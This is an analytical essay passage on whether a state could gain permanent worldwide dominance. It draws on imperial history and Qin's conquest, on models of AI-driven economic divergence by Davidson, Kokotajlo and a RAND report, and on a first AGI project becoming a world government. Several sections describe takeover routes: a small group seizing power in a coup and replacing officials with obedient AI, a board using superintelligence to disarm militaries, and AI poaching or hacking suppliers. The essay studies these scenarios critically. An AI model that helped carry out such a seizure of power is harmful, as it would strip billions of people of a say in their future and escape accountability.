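Distant territory can be unprofitable even when communication is fast. A CIA analyst judged that Cuba and Indochina were an economic drain on the Soviet Union, which accepted the cost for strategic reasons. Engelsberg Ideas' *Russia's imperial overstretch* describes the Soviet Union's own sprawling, multi-ethnic territory as an enormous burden.

Nationalism also makes empires harder to rule. An empire needs local taxpayers, clerks and soldiers because its own people are too few to fill these roles. In 1925, the United Kingdom had only about a tenth of the British Empire's population, while India had 71%. Once enough subjects see the empire as foreign and refuse to cooperate, it can't replace them or coerce them all. Spain's empire shrank from 13.7 million square kilometres in 1810 to 0.9 million in 1830, after most of Latin America won independence. France's shrank from 11.3 million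 in 1946 to 0.7 million in 1962. Recent occupation by foreign armies also contributed to both declines by weakening Spain and France.

Isolation may also deprive a state of the technology it needs to expand. A country that keeps out foreign engineers, machines and books has to reinvent what others have discovered. Tokugawa Japan, for example, had no steam warships when the American fleet arrived in 1853. The Soviet evidence is less clear. According to the CIA analyst, the Soviet economy grew by 5.9% a year in the 1950s, 4.9% from 1960 to 1973 and 2.7% from 1973 to 1980. World growth over the same periods was 4.8%, 5.2% and 3.3% a year.

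The closed Soviet economy outgrew the rest of the world for a decade, mainly by adding workers and machines, then fell behind when productivity stalled. The analyst attributes the slowdown to military spending, diminishing returns, a shortage of new workers and the need to spend more on consumer goods, rather than to closure itself. The much more open American economy grew more slowly than the Soviet one in all three periods, although it was already far richer.

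Schism limits the spread of a state's values even where believers take power abroad. The state can train and fund foreign believers, but once they rule, they have armies and interests of their own. Disputes over policy then become disputes over who understands the doctrine, and neither side can easily give way because each bases its right to rule on being correct.

Yugoslavia's leader, Josip Broz Tito, refused to take orders from Stalin, so Stalin had Yugoslavia expelled from the Soviet bloc in 1948. Mao Zedong objected when Stalin's successor, Nikita Khrushchev, denounced Stalin in 1956 and sought coexistence with the United States. The Soviet Union withdrew its advisers from China in 1960, and in 1969 the two countries' troops fought on their border. By 1980, a CIA analyst thought their rivalry sometimes appeared more virulent than the conflict between East and West.

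Moscow had less control over countries where communists had needed less help to win power. Yugoslavia, China and Albania, where the communists had won mainly with their own forces, all left the Soviet camp. The regimes in Hungary and Czechoslovakia depended much more on Soviet support, and when those countries tried to change course, in 1956 and 1968, Soviet troops stopped them.

### Whether closure prevents spread

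These cases suggest a trade-off between protecting a regime's values through closure and spreading them through openness, which exposes them to change. The Mongols generally tolerated their subjects' religions and eventually adopted several. By the mid-fourteenth century, the Mongol rulers of the Russian steppe were Muslims, as those of Persia had been, while those in China favoured Tibetan Buddhism. Britain's language and political institutions became established in several of today's largest countries, which have since changed the institutions to suit themselves.

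The trade-off between closing a country off and spreading its influence abroad is weaker than it looks. A government can restrict what comes in and still send its own ideas out, as the Soviet Union did, although it then needs diplomats and agents who know the outside world. Closure doesn't prevent conquest either. The Qing dynasty banned Christian missionaries in the 1720s and confined European sea trade to the port of Canton from 1757. Its territory still grew from 10.6 million square kilometres in 1725 to 14.7 million in 1790, mostly through overland expansion against weaker neighbours.

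A narrower version of the trade-off is easier to defend. A closed state can conquer its neighbours, but to win over people beyond the reach of its armies it has to rely on foreigners, who will adapt its doctrine to their own countries. The Soviet Union accepted that risk and ended up with communist rivals, while Hoxha, who would not tolerate other versions of the doctrine, was left with almost no followers outside Albania.

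### Balancing and the Qin conquest

Other states can also combine to stop an expanding power. Defense Priorities' *Grand Strategy* (2024) distinguishes internal balancing, in which states build up their own strength, from external balancing, in which they form alliances. In theory, the more powerful one state becomes, the more reason the others have to unite against it. Coalitions defeated Napoleon and Hitler.

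*Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) uses eight new case studies from outside modern Europe, covering more than 2,000 years, to examine whether a potential hegemon appeared in each system, whether other states balanced against it, and what explained the result. The cases include the Assyrian empire, the Greek cities' dealings with Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India and China, the Americas, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900. A companion book, *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007), gives the cases in full.

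Their findings contradict any theory that international systems tend towards balance, because lasting hegemonies formed regularly. Threatened states often waited for one another to resist, were unsure which power was the most dangerous, or failed to copy the reforms that had made the leading state strong. Where no hegemon emerged, the main reason was often that the strongest state couldn't administer what it conquered, or that contact with the outside world brought in new competitors, rather than that other states balanced against it.

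The eight cases are not a random sample, and they rest on historians' judgements about motives and causes, so we can't use them to estimate how often balancing fails. But other work has reached similar conclusions. *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, a post on the international-relations blog Duck of Minerva, summarises a review of four volumes and concludes that strong versions of the theory are inconsistent with the evidence, though a weak version might hold.

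China is the strongest counterexample to the idea that rivals will always stop a conqueror. The political scientist Victoria Tin-bor Hui (2008), in *War and State Formation in Ancient China and Early Modern Europe*, argues that from 656 to 221 BC China was a system of sovereign territorial states similar to early modern Europe. The state of Qin conquered all the others, which no European state managed to do. Hui's motivating question, quoted in Castro's *The Chinese Case Against Balance of Power*, is why people who study Europe take checks and balances for granted, while people who study China take a coercive universal empire for granted.

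Hui argues that two sets of forces compete in any such system. Balancing and the rising cost of expansion work against domination. Reforms that strengthen the state, diplomacy that divides its opponents, and ruthless tricks such as bribery and deception work in favour of it. The outcome depends on how well each side uses these forces, so neither balance nor empire is the natural result.

Qin was not the strongest of the Chinese states at first. From 356 BC its minister Shang Yang registered the population, gave land to peasants in return for taxes and military service, and tied social rank to success in battle. This let Qin raise very large armies without depending on its nobles. Its rivals formed several alliances against it, but Qin broke them up by offering separate deals, bribing ministers, and staying friendly with distant states while it attacked nearby ones. Between 230 and 221 BC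 it conquered the six remaining states one by one. It governed them through officials it could appoint and dismiss, which made them easier to hold.

European rulers relied more often on mercenaries, loans and the sale of public offices to wage war, and Hui believes these shortcuts weakened them. Cause and effect are hard to separate, because a state that is already winning can more easily carry out thorough reform. Weapons may also have mattered. Taagepera writes that Qin conquered its rivals with light cavalry, which had recently reached China.

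Qin's empire covered about 2.3 million square kilometres, less than 2% of the world's land, although perhaps a quarter of the world's people lived there. It also had trouble passing on its values. The dynasty fell in 206 BC, only fifteen years after it unified China, according to Broadstreet's *Why War Didn’t Make the Chinese State*. The Han dynasty, which followed, kept much of Qin's administrative system but came to favour Confucianism over Legalism, Qin's harsh official philosophy.

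Qin's rivals had no great power outside the Chinese state system to call on for help. In several of the other cases, such outside powers kept competition going. States today also have no outside power to call on, because international politics now covers the whole planet.

### How much the past can tell us

The fact that nobody has yet conquered the world is weaker evidence that conquest is unlikely to succeed than it might seem. Suppose five states had made serious, independent attempts, each with the same chance of success. Even if that chance were 45%, all five would fail about one time in twenty. With twenty attempts, the same would be true if each had a 14% chance. The real number of attempts is small, since most empires had regional aims and no ruler before about 1500 knew how large the world was.

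The record of closed regimes is also a biased sample, because small, poor or recently defeated states have more reason to shut themselves in. Albania had fewer than three million people and was unlikely to spread its system under any policy. Japan closed itself a few decades after failing to conquer Korea. To find out whether closure limits a state's reach, we would need to compare closed and open states of equal strength and ambition, and there are almost no such pairs.

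The Soviet Union is the best available test because it was large, closed and eager to spread its system. But it also had central planning and much richer opponents. In 1980, NATO's combined output was nearly three times the Warsaw Pact's. A single case can't show how much of the Soviet failure was due to closure.

No past state had a technology that could do the work of its governors, soldiers and scientists, so the historical limits may not apply to a state with advanced AI. But no state has yet overcome those limits on a world scale.

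### What AI would have to change

Balancing would fail worldwide only if AI made one state stronger than all the others combined before they could agree on a response or copy its methods. The CIA analyst estimated that the United States had perhaps 40% to 50% of world output during the Second World War, when fighting had ruined many of its competitors. By 1980 its share was 22.7%. AI might also help a state repeat Qin's diplomacy, for instance by working out which offer would tempt each member of a coalition to leave.

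Distance would stop limiting empires if AI systems could replace governors, reliably obey the central government, and cost less than the province yielded. This would be a much bigger change than the telegraph, which sped up orders but still left people to carry them out. The central government would need a solution to the alignment problem and a way to keep control of its systems if local people seized the computers they ran on.

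Nationalist resistance would be much weaker if machines replaced the local taxpayers, clerks and soldiers that empires need. But the people there still wouldn't share their rulers' values unless AI also changed beliefs across the whole population.

Closure would stop causing stagnation only if a closed state's AI kept pace with the AI of open countries, which could share discoveries with one another.

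Allied governments would stop splitting over doctrine only if they could no longer interpret it for themselves. A shared AI that settled disputes could bring this about, as long as every ally had to obey it and none could retrain or replace it. Tito and Mao could defy Moscow because they had their own armies, and a future ally with its own computers and engineers could do the same.

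## Outgrowing the rest of the world economically

A state could become stronger than all the others combined without conquering any of them, if its economy grew much faster than theirs. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether growth alone could give a country a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for technological and other advantages large enough to allow complete world domination. Davidson describes his conclusions as tentative and sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader.

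### Why a lead might widen

In recent history, countries' economies have grown roughly exponentially, doubling about every 30 years. When two economies grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratio between them stays the same. American output is about eight times British output, and still would be in a century if both grew at 2.3% a year.

Davidson thinks AGI would probably make growth superexponential, meaning the growth rate would keep rising. Today a country can invest its output in machines and buildings, but it can't quickly produce more workers. With AGI and capable robots, it could also turn output into labour, which would produce more output that could be turned into still more labour. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

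He illustrates the idea with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

Suppose one bloc starts with 60% of world output and another with 40%, and k = 1. The unit of time is arbitrary.

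| Time | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 60% |
| 1 | 1.50 | 0.67 | 69% |
| 1.5 | 6.00 | 1.00 | 86% |
| 1.6 | 15.00 | 1.11 | 93% |

The equation gives the leader infinite output at about t = 1.67, so it must stop being accurate before then. The argument depends on how much output grows before physical limits slow it down. To reach 99% of the total, the leader in this example must increase its output almost 200-fold. Davidson estimates that a country could come to dominate world output only if growth became fast enough to double output every couple of years. He finds this plausible because he thinks the best possible technology could double both AI labour and physical infrastructure in weeks.

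Even then, the lead might not last. Once the leader had invented everything there was to invent, it would stop growing and the others would catch up, unless it had already claimed most of the resources in space.

### Trade and self-sufficiency

The equation treats each bloc as a closed economy. But if countries trade freely, their growth depends on the size of the whole trading area. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it cut itself off while the rest kept trading with one another, its share would fall from 25% to 10% by t = 1 under the equation (again with k = 1). A country can therefore outgrow the rest only if it starts with more than half of world output, or belongs to a bloc that does.

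Davidson thinks a lead in AI could take the United States past half of world output. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he calculates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. He seems to be multiplying the ratio of American output to everyone else's, since multiplying the American share by eight would give 200%. That ratio is now about 1 to 3, and eight times that is 8 to 3, or a share of about 73%.

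The comparison is only suggestive. Britain started from a very small share and never came near half of world output, and other countries later industrialised and overtook it. China could also pass half if it led in AI, particularly if superintelligence required a huge industrial build-up. A coalition would need to gain less, because the United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

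Another difficulty is that no country makes everything its growth depends on. The most advanced chips require machines from the Dutch company ASML, and the United States would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows before it could replace them. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third. If the United States had more than half of world output before the break, it would still have more than half afterwards. It could threaten to end trade to negotiate terms that kept it on course to outgrow the others, or it could withdraw from trade gradually, so that its growth slowed but its output never fell. If its economy were doubling every year or even every week, it would soon make up the loss.

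His reply assumes that the break would hurt both sides equally. But if a leader with 60% of world output lost two-thirds of its own output while the rest of the world lost only half, the two sides would end up equal and the leader would lose its majority. Other countries could try to cause this by withholding whatever the leader would find hardest to replace.

### Copying the leader

Davidson finds it much harder to answer the objection that technology spreads to other countries. A country at the technological frontier has to make discoveries itself, while countries behind it can buy, copy or steal them. This is why countries such as Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for long periods of the twentieth century, a pattern economists call catch-up growth.

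AI companies have already learned from one another in this way. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, it published a graph showing that the model performed better when it used more computing power to answer. Davidson thinks the announcement alone made such systems much easier to reproduce. Rivals can also train their own models on the answers of an AI that a company sells access to, and they can buy robots and chips and take them apart to see how they work.

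Davidson expects a lot of diffusion by default, even if the United States has a big lead in AGI. An AI system can design a better robot, but building it still requires factories, machines, raw materials and, at first, human labor, and most of these are outside the United States. American AI companies would therefore earn a lot by selling their systems' advice abroad. In Davidson's example, American AI teaches German workers to build advanced robots in existing German factories, and those robots then build more robots in Germany. If several American companies compete for this business, most of the profit might go to the Germans.

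To prevent this, the American government would have to block sales that its own companies badly want to make, which would lower national income and might let Chinese competitors take the business. It would also have to exclude friendly democracies from trade and make the whole world poorer, including its own citizens. Davidson thinks many Americans would dislike this. He can more easily imagine a small group doing it after seizing power in a coup and replacing officials with obedient AI. But he thinks the most likely route is an alliance led by the United States that extends existing US export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. China could lead a similar bloc.

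He concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop diffusion. He doesn't know whether any country would make that effort.

### Whether a lead of a few months would be enough

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks Davidson expects too much diffusion. Engineers take months or years to buy a foreign product, work out how it was made and reproduce it. If the leading country's technology advanced a hundred times faster than normal while other countries' engineers still worked at human speed, their copies would be long out of date by the time they finished. Leaks would also become rarer, because AI systems would hold the important secrets, leaving no human employees to bribe or recruit.

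On these assumptions, a six-month lead equals about 50 years of ordinary progress. Kokotajlo thinks that even a small country such as Israel could then outgrow the rest of the world, provided nobody attacked it or cut off its trade.

Davidson answers that AI should speed up copying as much as invention, and that copying is easier because engineers start with a working product or at least some clues. Kokotajlo agrees that this would be true if Germany and Brazil had AI as good as the leader's. But he is imagining a period in which only one country has superintelligence, and systems six months older might be far too slow to help. Davidson accepts that such a gap could be enormous and might leave German engineers unable to catch up using Chinese AI.

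Researchers still disagree about how quickly the leader could turn better AI into factories and machines. If the leader has a quarter of the world's physical capital and nobody else's grows, it must triple its stock to reach half. To do that in six months, it has to double its stock about every 3.8 months. Davidson earlier guessed that physical capital would double about once a year soon after AGI arrives. At that rate, tripling takes about 19 months, by which time the followers may have equally good AI. He now thinks faster doubling is more plausible, because the leader would be using the much better AI that exists after an intelligence explosion. Kokotajlo expects rapid software progress and rapid industrial growth to overlap, so that the leader would already have most of the useful capital when its rivals caught up in AI.

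Foreign firms and governments would have some bargaining power during this period. ASML could wait six months and deal with the country in second place, and Germany could tax robot factories on its soil. Kokotajlo replies that a superintelligence could poach ASML's suppliers or hack its computers. He also points out that European colonisers built many factories and railways on other people's land, and those people were not the main beneficiaries.

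Kokotajlo's argument is sound if one country has superintelligence for months while nobody else has anything close, and if industry can expand many times faster than it ever has. If industry can't expand that fast, a short lead in AI would end before the country gained a lead in much else.

### Whether the winners would stay together

Davidson also considers whether the prospect of later splits would deter a bloc from forming. Suppose 100 people each control 1% of world output. Fifty-one of them could trade only with one another and outgrow the other 49. But then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. Anyone who foresaw this might refuse to join the original 51.

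He suggests that some people would take the risk, as coup plotters do, and that AI might make binding promises possible. He finds two other replies more convincing. A single country's government can stop half of its economy from breaking away, and a shared ideology such as democracy might hold a coalition together.

The splits between communist states are evidence against relying on shared ideology to keep countries allied. Democratic allies have argued less about doctrine, but none has ever had the chance to make the others economically irrelevant.

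### The RAND model

Davidson discusses diffusion in words but leaves it out of his equation. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report, models diffusion and investment together for two blocs, a leader and a follower. Sytsma uses "decisive economic advantage" to mean a situation in which economic feedback widens the leader's lead instead of eroding it, so that the follower can't afford any response that would restore the balance soon enough to be strategically useful.

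The model tracks how far the leader is ahead in the quality of its AI (x), in how widely its economy uses AI (z) and in the hardware available to run it (h). Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so zero means that the blocs are equal. After the initial head start has faded, the gaps change according to

dx/dt = λ₁x + β·min(z, h)

dz/dt = λ₂z + ρx − τ·max(z − h, 0)

dh/dt = λ₃h + μy,

where y is the gap in income per person, which depends on the other gaps and on investment in ordinary capital.

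The λ terms describe how each gap changes on its own. If λ₁ is negative, knowledge spreads and the follower catches up; at −0.14, the technology gap halves every five years. If λ₁ is positive, better AI helps the leader build still better AI faster than knowledge leaks out, which is how Sytsma represents an intelligence explosion. The other terms link the gaps together. Using AI widely teaches its developers how to improve it (β), better AI gets used more widely (ρ), and higher income pays for more hardware (μ). If the leader wants to use more AI than its hardware can run, τ holds the leader back.

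A lead can therefore keep growing without an intelligence explosion. When hardware is plentiful and λ₁ is negative, the gaps widen if

βρ > λ₁λ₂.

Suppose λ₁ and λ₂ are both −0.2, so that each gap alone would halve in about three and a half years. λ₁λ₂ is then 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, βρ is 0.01, which is less than λ₁λ₂, so the follower catches up. If both are 0.9, βρ is 0.81 and the leader pulls away, even though its discoveries spread just as fast as before. When hardware is scarce, the leader can also pull away by spending its higher income on hardware that the follower can't afford.

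Sytsma had no reliable values for many of these parameters, so the report uses a Monte Carlo simulation, which runs the model many times with randomly chosen values. The 4,000 runs were divided among eight scenarios that combined a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months with fast or slow investment. In each scenario, the follower was on course to catch up in about 20% to 24% of the runs. In 39% to 62%, depending on the scenario, the leader's income per person reached a hundred times the follower's within 20 years. Starting from equal incomes, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster to reach that ratio. In the remaining runs, the gap was on course to widen slowly, and the leader was on average only 30% richer after 20 years.

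A longer head start made extreme gaps more common. When investment was fast, a hundredfold gap appeared in 46% of runs with a three-month head start and 62% of runs with a two-year one. But in this model, only the feedback determines whether gaps eventually widen or close. The model therefore supports Kokotajlo's view that a short lead could be enough, but only where the feedback already favours the leader.

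An intelligence explosion occurred in 96% of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap. Runs with an explosion took about ten years on average to reach it, and those without one generally took longer.

Sytsma also tested policies the follower could adopt once the leader was five times richer. Denial restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and the supplies it needs to expand. Containment keeps the leader's AI out of allied and other foreign markets. The table gives the share of hundredfold gaps that each policy averted within the 20 years.

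| Policy | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Denial weakens the links between income, hardware and learning, so it works well when those links cause the gap. In an intelligence explosion, the leader's AI is already improving itself, and denial mostly delays the result by about a year. Acting earlier helps, but even the earliest strong denial prevented the result in only about a quarter of these cases.

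The figures for cases without an explosion come from only about 80 runs. The simulations also don't model whether a country that is already five times poorer could enforce such restrictions. Today the United States, the leader in AI, restricts chip sales to China. In the model's terms, those controls help the leader stay ahead.

### Why the simulation shares are not probabilities

The results of 39% to 62% depend on which parameter values Sytsma included, and every value within a range was equally likely to be chosen, regardless of the evidence for it. They therefore don't give the probability that one bloc will become a hundred times richer.

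The choice matters most for λ₁, which ranged from −0.30 to 0.50. Five-eighths of that range is above zero, so about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs began with the assumption of an intelligence explosion. Of these, 1,942 reached a hundredfold gap, or about 78%. Only 82 of the other 1,500 or so did, which is about 5.5%. Someone who thought that λ₁ had just a 10% chance of being positive would get a very different overall figure from the same simulations:

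0.1 × 78% + 0.9 × 5.5% ≈ 13%.

If the chance were 90%, the figure would be about 70%. The simulations show how much depends on this parameter, but they give no information about its true value.

The upper limit of 0.50 also relies on an assumption about diffusion. Sytsma supposes that automated research makes software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress affects the quality of AI across the economy, and that a quarter of the speed-up survives as a gap between the blocs after imitation and leaks. Davidson and Kokotajlo disagree about how much of the speed-up would survive. If almost none did, the speed-up would not make λ₁ positive, however quickly the leader's AI improved itself.

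Catch-up may also get easier as the gap widens, because a country that is far behind has more to copy. The model leaves this out by keeping each λ fixed. Sytsma notes that including it would make divergence less common, and that gaps that would otherwise grow forever would level off, though perhaps at a very high level.

All the runs assume that AGI exists, can fully replace human labour and reliably does what its owners want. They also leave out alliances and political responses. Sytsma says that a decisive economic advantage may not be permanent and doesn't imply that the leader can coerce anyone. So even if the model is right about the economics, it supports only part of the premise of reach.

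### How far ahead the United States is

By most public measures, American AI was a few months ahead of Chinese AI in late 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, scored models on a common scale and measured how long ago a publicly available proprietary model had first matched each open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The best open-weight model on 3 December was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had matched or beaten 93 days earlier. This lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grows daily until a better open-weight model appears. The leading proprietary model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

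Other estimates are somewhat larger. The research group Epoch AI put the average lag of open-weight models at four months from January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on those with public questions and 8 to 10 months on those with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not, so the private benchmarks may be more reliable. However, Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that when Moonshot launched the model in October, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 with 58.

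These figures cover only released models. Raschka notes that the labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The real American lead could therefore be longer, and a company could extend it without outsiders noticing by using its best systems only for its own research.

A three-month lag also means more when progress is faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a METR analysis of figures OpenAI published for 13 of its models, found that pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before, in this case OpenAI's own code. If other leading companies had improved at the same pace, 93 days of progress would now reduce loss by as much as 22 months did before.

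This calculation probably exaggerates the change. *gw's Shortform* (2026), by a pseudonymous LessWrong user, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then benefited from all the research accumulated in that time at once. If so, the sudden improvement was partly a recovery, and it won't necessarily continue. Loss also misses much of what makes a model useful. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) points out that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. And since the data come from one American company, they can't show whether China is falling behind.

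The acceleration appears smaller on a broader measure. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the increase to AI doing AI research, and found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. This is some evidence of the feedback behind an intelligence explosion, but λ₁ is positive only if the leader gains from that feedback faster than its rivals catch up.

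So far, the public models don't show this happening. By Raschka's measure, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when it came out in January 2025, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November. If the whole frontier is now moving twice as fast, halving the lag leaves the capability gap about the same. Three releases are too few to establish a trend, but they are consistent with the follower speeding up along with the leader.

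Companies are already trying to slow diffusion for commercial reasons. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this was to protect confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Davidson is probably right that stopping diffusion altogether would take a large government effort, but companies may slow some of it without one.

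America's advantage in hardware looks more durable than its advantage in model quality. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because demand had overwhelmed its computers. In RAND's terms, China was close behind in technology but couldn't deploy it as widely. Moonshot responded by releasing the weights, which let other organisations run the model on their own machines.

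This spreads the model, but it may not give Moonshot the same benefits as serving the customers itself. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that companies with closed models could pull ahead by training on feedback from their users, and stresses that further investment depends on revenue. Sytsma calls these links β and μ. They could turn an American lead in customers and computers into a lasting lead in technology, even if Chinese researchers kept copying every published idea.

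Neither country is close to meeting Davidson's conditions. The United States produces about a quarter of world output and leads by a few months in publicly available AI. A lead that short would be decisive only if AI progress became much faster and industry could keep up.

### Wealth without a change in values

If one country does outgrow the world, the economic argument gives no reason to expect the others to adopt its values. In the earlier example, the follower's share falls from 40% to 7%, but its output nearly triples. Its citizens are much richer, and its government has more money to run schools, courts and police as it likes. China relied heavily on foreign technology and markets during its long period of catch-up growth, yet the Communist Party stayed in power throughout.

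A country that outgrew the rest of the world could lock in its values globally without persuading anyone else to adopt them. If every other country became too weak to affect the future, that country's values might be the only ones to shape it, even if billions of people rejected them. But relative poverty doesn't always make a state powerless. North Korea is far poorer than South Korea, yet its nuclear weapons give other governments good reason to leave its regime alone.

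The leading country's own values might also change. To block diffusion, a liberal democracy would have to restrict trade, guard its discoveries from friendly countries and give its government close control over its AI companies. If a small group did this after a coup, the country that outgrew the world would have the same name and territory, but the values with worldwide influence would be the group's. Similarly, a company's values would have that influence if it outgrew the world by itself, which Davidson thinks is conceivable if it had a monopoly on the best AI and could expand its factories fast enough. The conditions that make economic dominance easier to achieve therefore make it less likely that the dominant values would be those the nation started with.

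## Military coercion and imposed regimes

A country with a large lead in AI could threaten other states, disarm them or replace their governments before its economy had far outgrown theirs. To make its values permanent worldwide, it would have to subdue every major power, including those with nuclear weapons. The conquered societies would also have to adopt its values or be unable to resist them.

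To rule the world by force, a state would have to gain a decisive strategic advantage (a lead large enough for complete world domination), use it and keep it. In *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a guide to Bostrom's chapter on the subject, Katja Grace asks separately whether an AI project will gain such an advantage and whether it will use it to form a singleton. A government able to disarm every rival might still decline to do so because its leaders thought the attempt too risky or wrong. Keeping the advantage is harder still, because other states can copy the technology or rebuild their forces. Bostrom suggests that a state with this advantage could use it to stop others from catching up, but it would have to keep doing so for as long as it wanted to rule.

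Grace also notes that AI could become more capable than all of humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage. Different people might control different copies of it, as usually happens with new technology.

### The first AGI project as a world government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a short note labeled as work in progress, argues that the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government. It assumes that developers can align AGI, which means somebody has to decide what the AGI will obey. The obvious arrangement is to give the project's governing board the final say whenever the instructions are unclear or need changing. The board would then control the AGI and every later system the AGI helped to build.

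If AGI quickly led to superintelligence, the board would have an enormous lead over everyone else. The note lists things the board could then do, such as automating more than 99% of the economy, building an army very quickly, disarming other militaries without bloodshed and seizing the resources of space, though it calls these examples speculative. The board might give power back, for instance by releasing its models to the public, but nobody could force it to.

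The argument holds only if the intelligence explosion is fast enough to leave rivals little time, lasts long enough to produce vastly better systems, and depends little on anyone outside the project. Everyone else must also fail to stop the project in time. Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely to get that far, because its own government can watch it and take it over. A government project would face opposition only from other governments, but they could threaten war or withhold chipmaking parts until the leader shared its AI. A group of allied governments would be harder to stop, since it could include the whole chip supply chain and would face fewer opponents.

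Any single nation that wants its values to prevail faces a difficulty, because one of the best ways to protect the project from foreign interference is to let foreign governments join it, and they will want a say in return. Forethought favours a coalition of democracies with fixed, weighted votes and a temporary charter that its members would renegotiate after some years. Even if the United States had the most votes, a world government that grew out of such a project would reflect a bargain among its members.

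Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who contributed a reply to Grace's guide, doubts that a small group could get so far ahead. New technology normally spreads, and a small group does further research more slowly than the rest of the world unless its advantage makes up for its size. He calculates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he considers conceivable but unlikely. When a reader objected that the team would need to beat only the world's armies, not its whole economy, Christiano replied that even a 1,000-fold increase would leave it smaller than those armies. His figures make a good case that a start-up is unlikely to take over, but a government that already has one of the world's strongest militaries could succeed with a much smaller increase.

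### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945 to August 1949, and it didn't take over the world. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, which retells Bostrom's chapter, describes two ways it might have tried. It could have built up its arsenal and threatened to destroy the Soviet nuclear programme, carrying out the threat if necessary. Or it could have used its monopoly to bargain for a world government with sole control of nuclear weapons.

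The philosopher Bertrand Russell at times favoured preventive war against the Soviet Union, as did the mathematician John von Neumann. According to a passage quoted in *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, von Neumann was confident that Soviet spies had already obtained many details of the atomic bomb's design. He expected the Soviet Union to build its own bomb before long and thought war would then be inevitable, so he saw no point in waiting.

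The American government proposed a form of the bargain, the Baruch Plan, in June 1946. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) lists it among seven proposals that officials and scientists made between 1944 and 1946. The plan would have handed nuclear technology to an international agency under the United Nations, and the permanent members of the Security Council would have lost their veto over penalties for violations. Stalin refused because he could see that the United States and its friends would outvote him. The Soviet counterproposal, also from June 1946, would have banned the weapons first and left inspections for later.

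Americans probably would not have accepted international control either. The Stimson Center's *80 Years with the Bomb* notes that news of Soviet atomic spying broke in late 1945 and early 1946. President Truman would have had to persuade the public to give up a very expensive weapon in return for Stalin's promise not to build one.

The nuclear monopoly was also much weaker than it sounds. *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a book chapter, counts 2 American warheads in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. Sandboxx's *Could America have taken over the world after WWII* cites a 1945 study in which the US Army Air Forces concluded that destroying the Soviet war machine would take at least 39 bombs. The United States didn't have that many until 1948. By the middle of that year, its assembly teams could prepare two bombs a day, so preparing 39 would have taken nearly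 three weeks.

Only about 30 to 35 bombers could carry the bombs before mid-1948, and they had to fly from foreign bases to reach Soviet targets. When General Curtis LeMay took over Strategic Air Command late that year, he ordered a practice attack in which no crew hit its target. About half the simulated bombs would have landed more than three kilometres away.

The Soviet army had about 175 divisions, while the Western powers could assemble roughly ten in Europe. American planners thought the Soviets could overrun the whole continent within six months, perhaps two. They planned to retreat, bomb Soviet industry for as long as it took, and raise a new army to fight its way back. They didn't expect atomic bombing alone to win the war.

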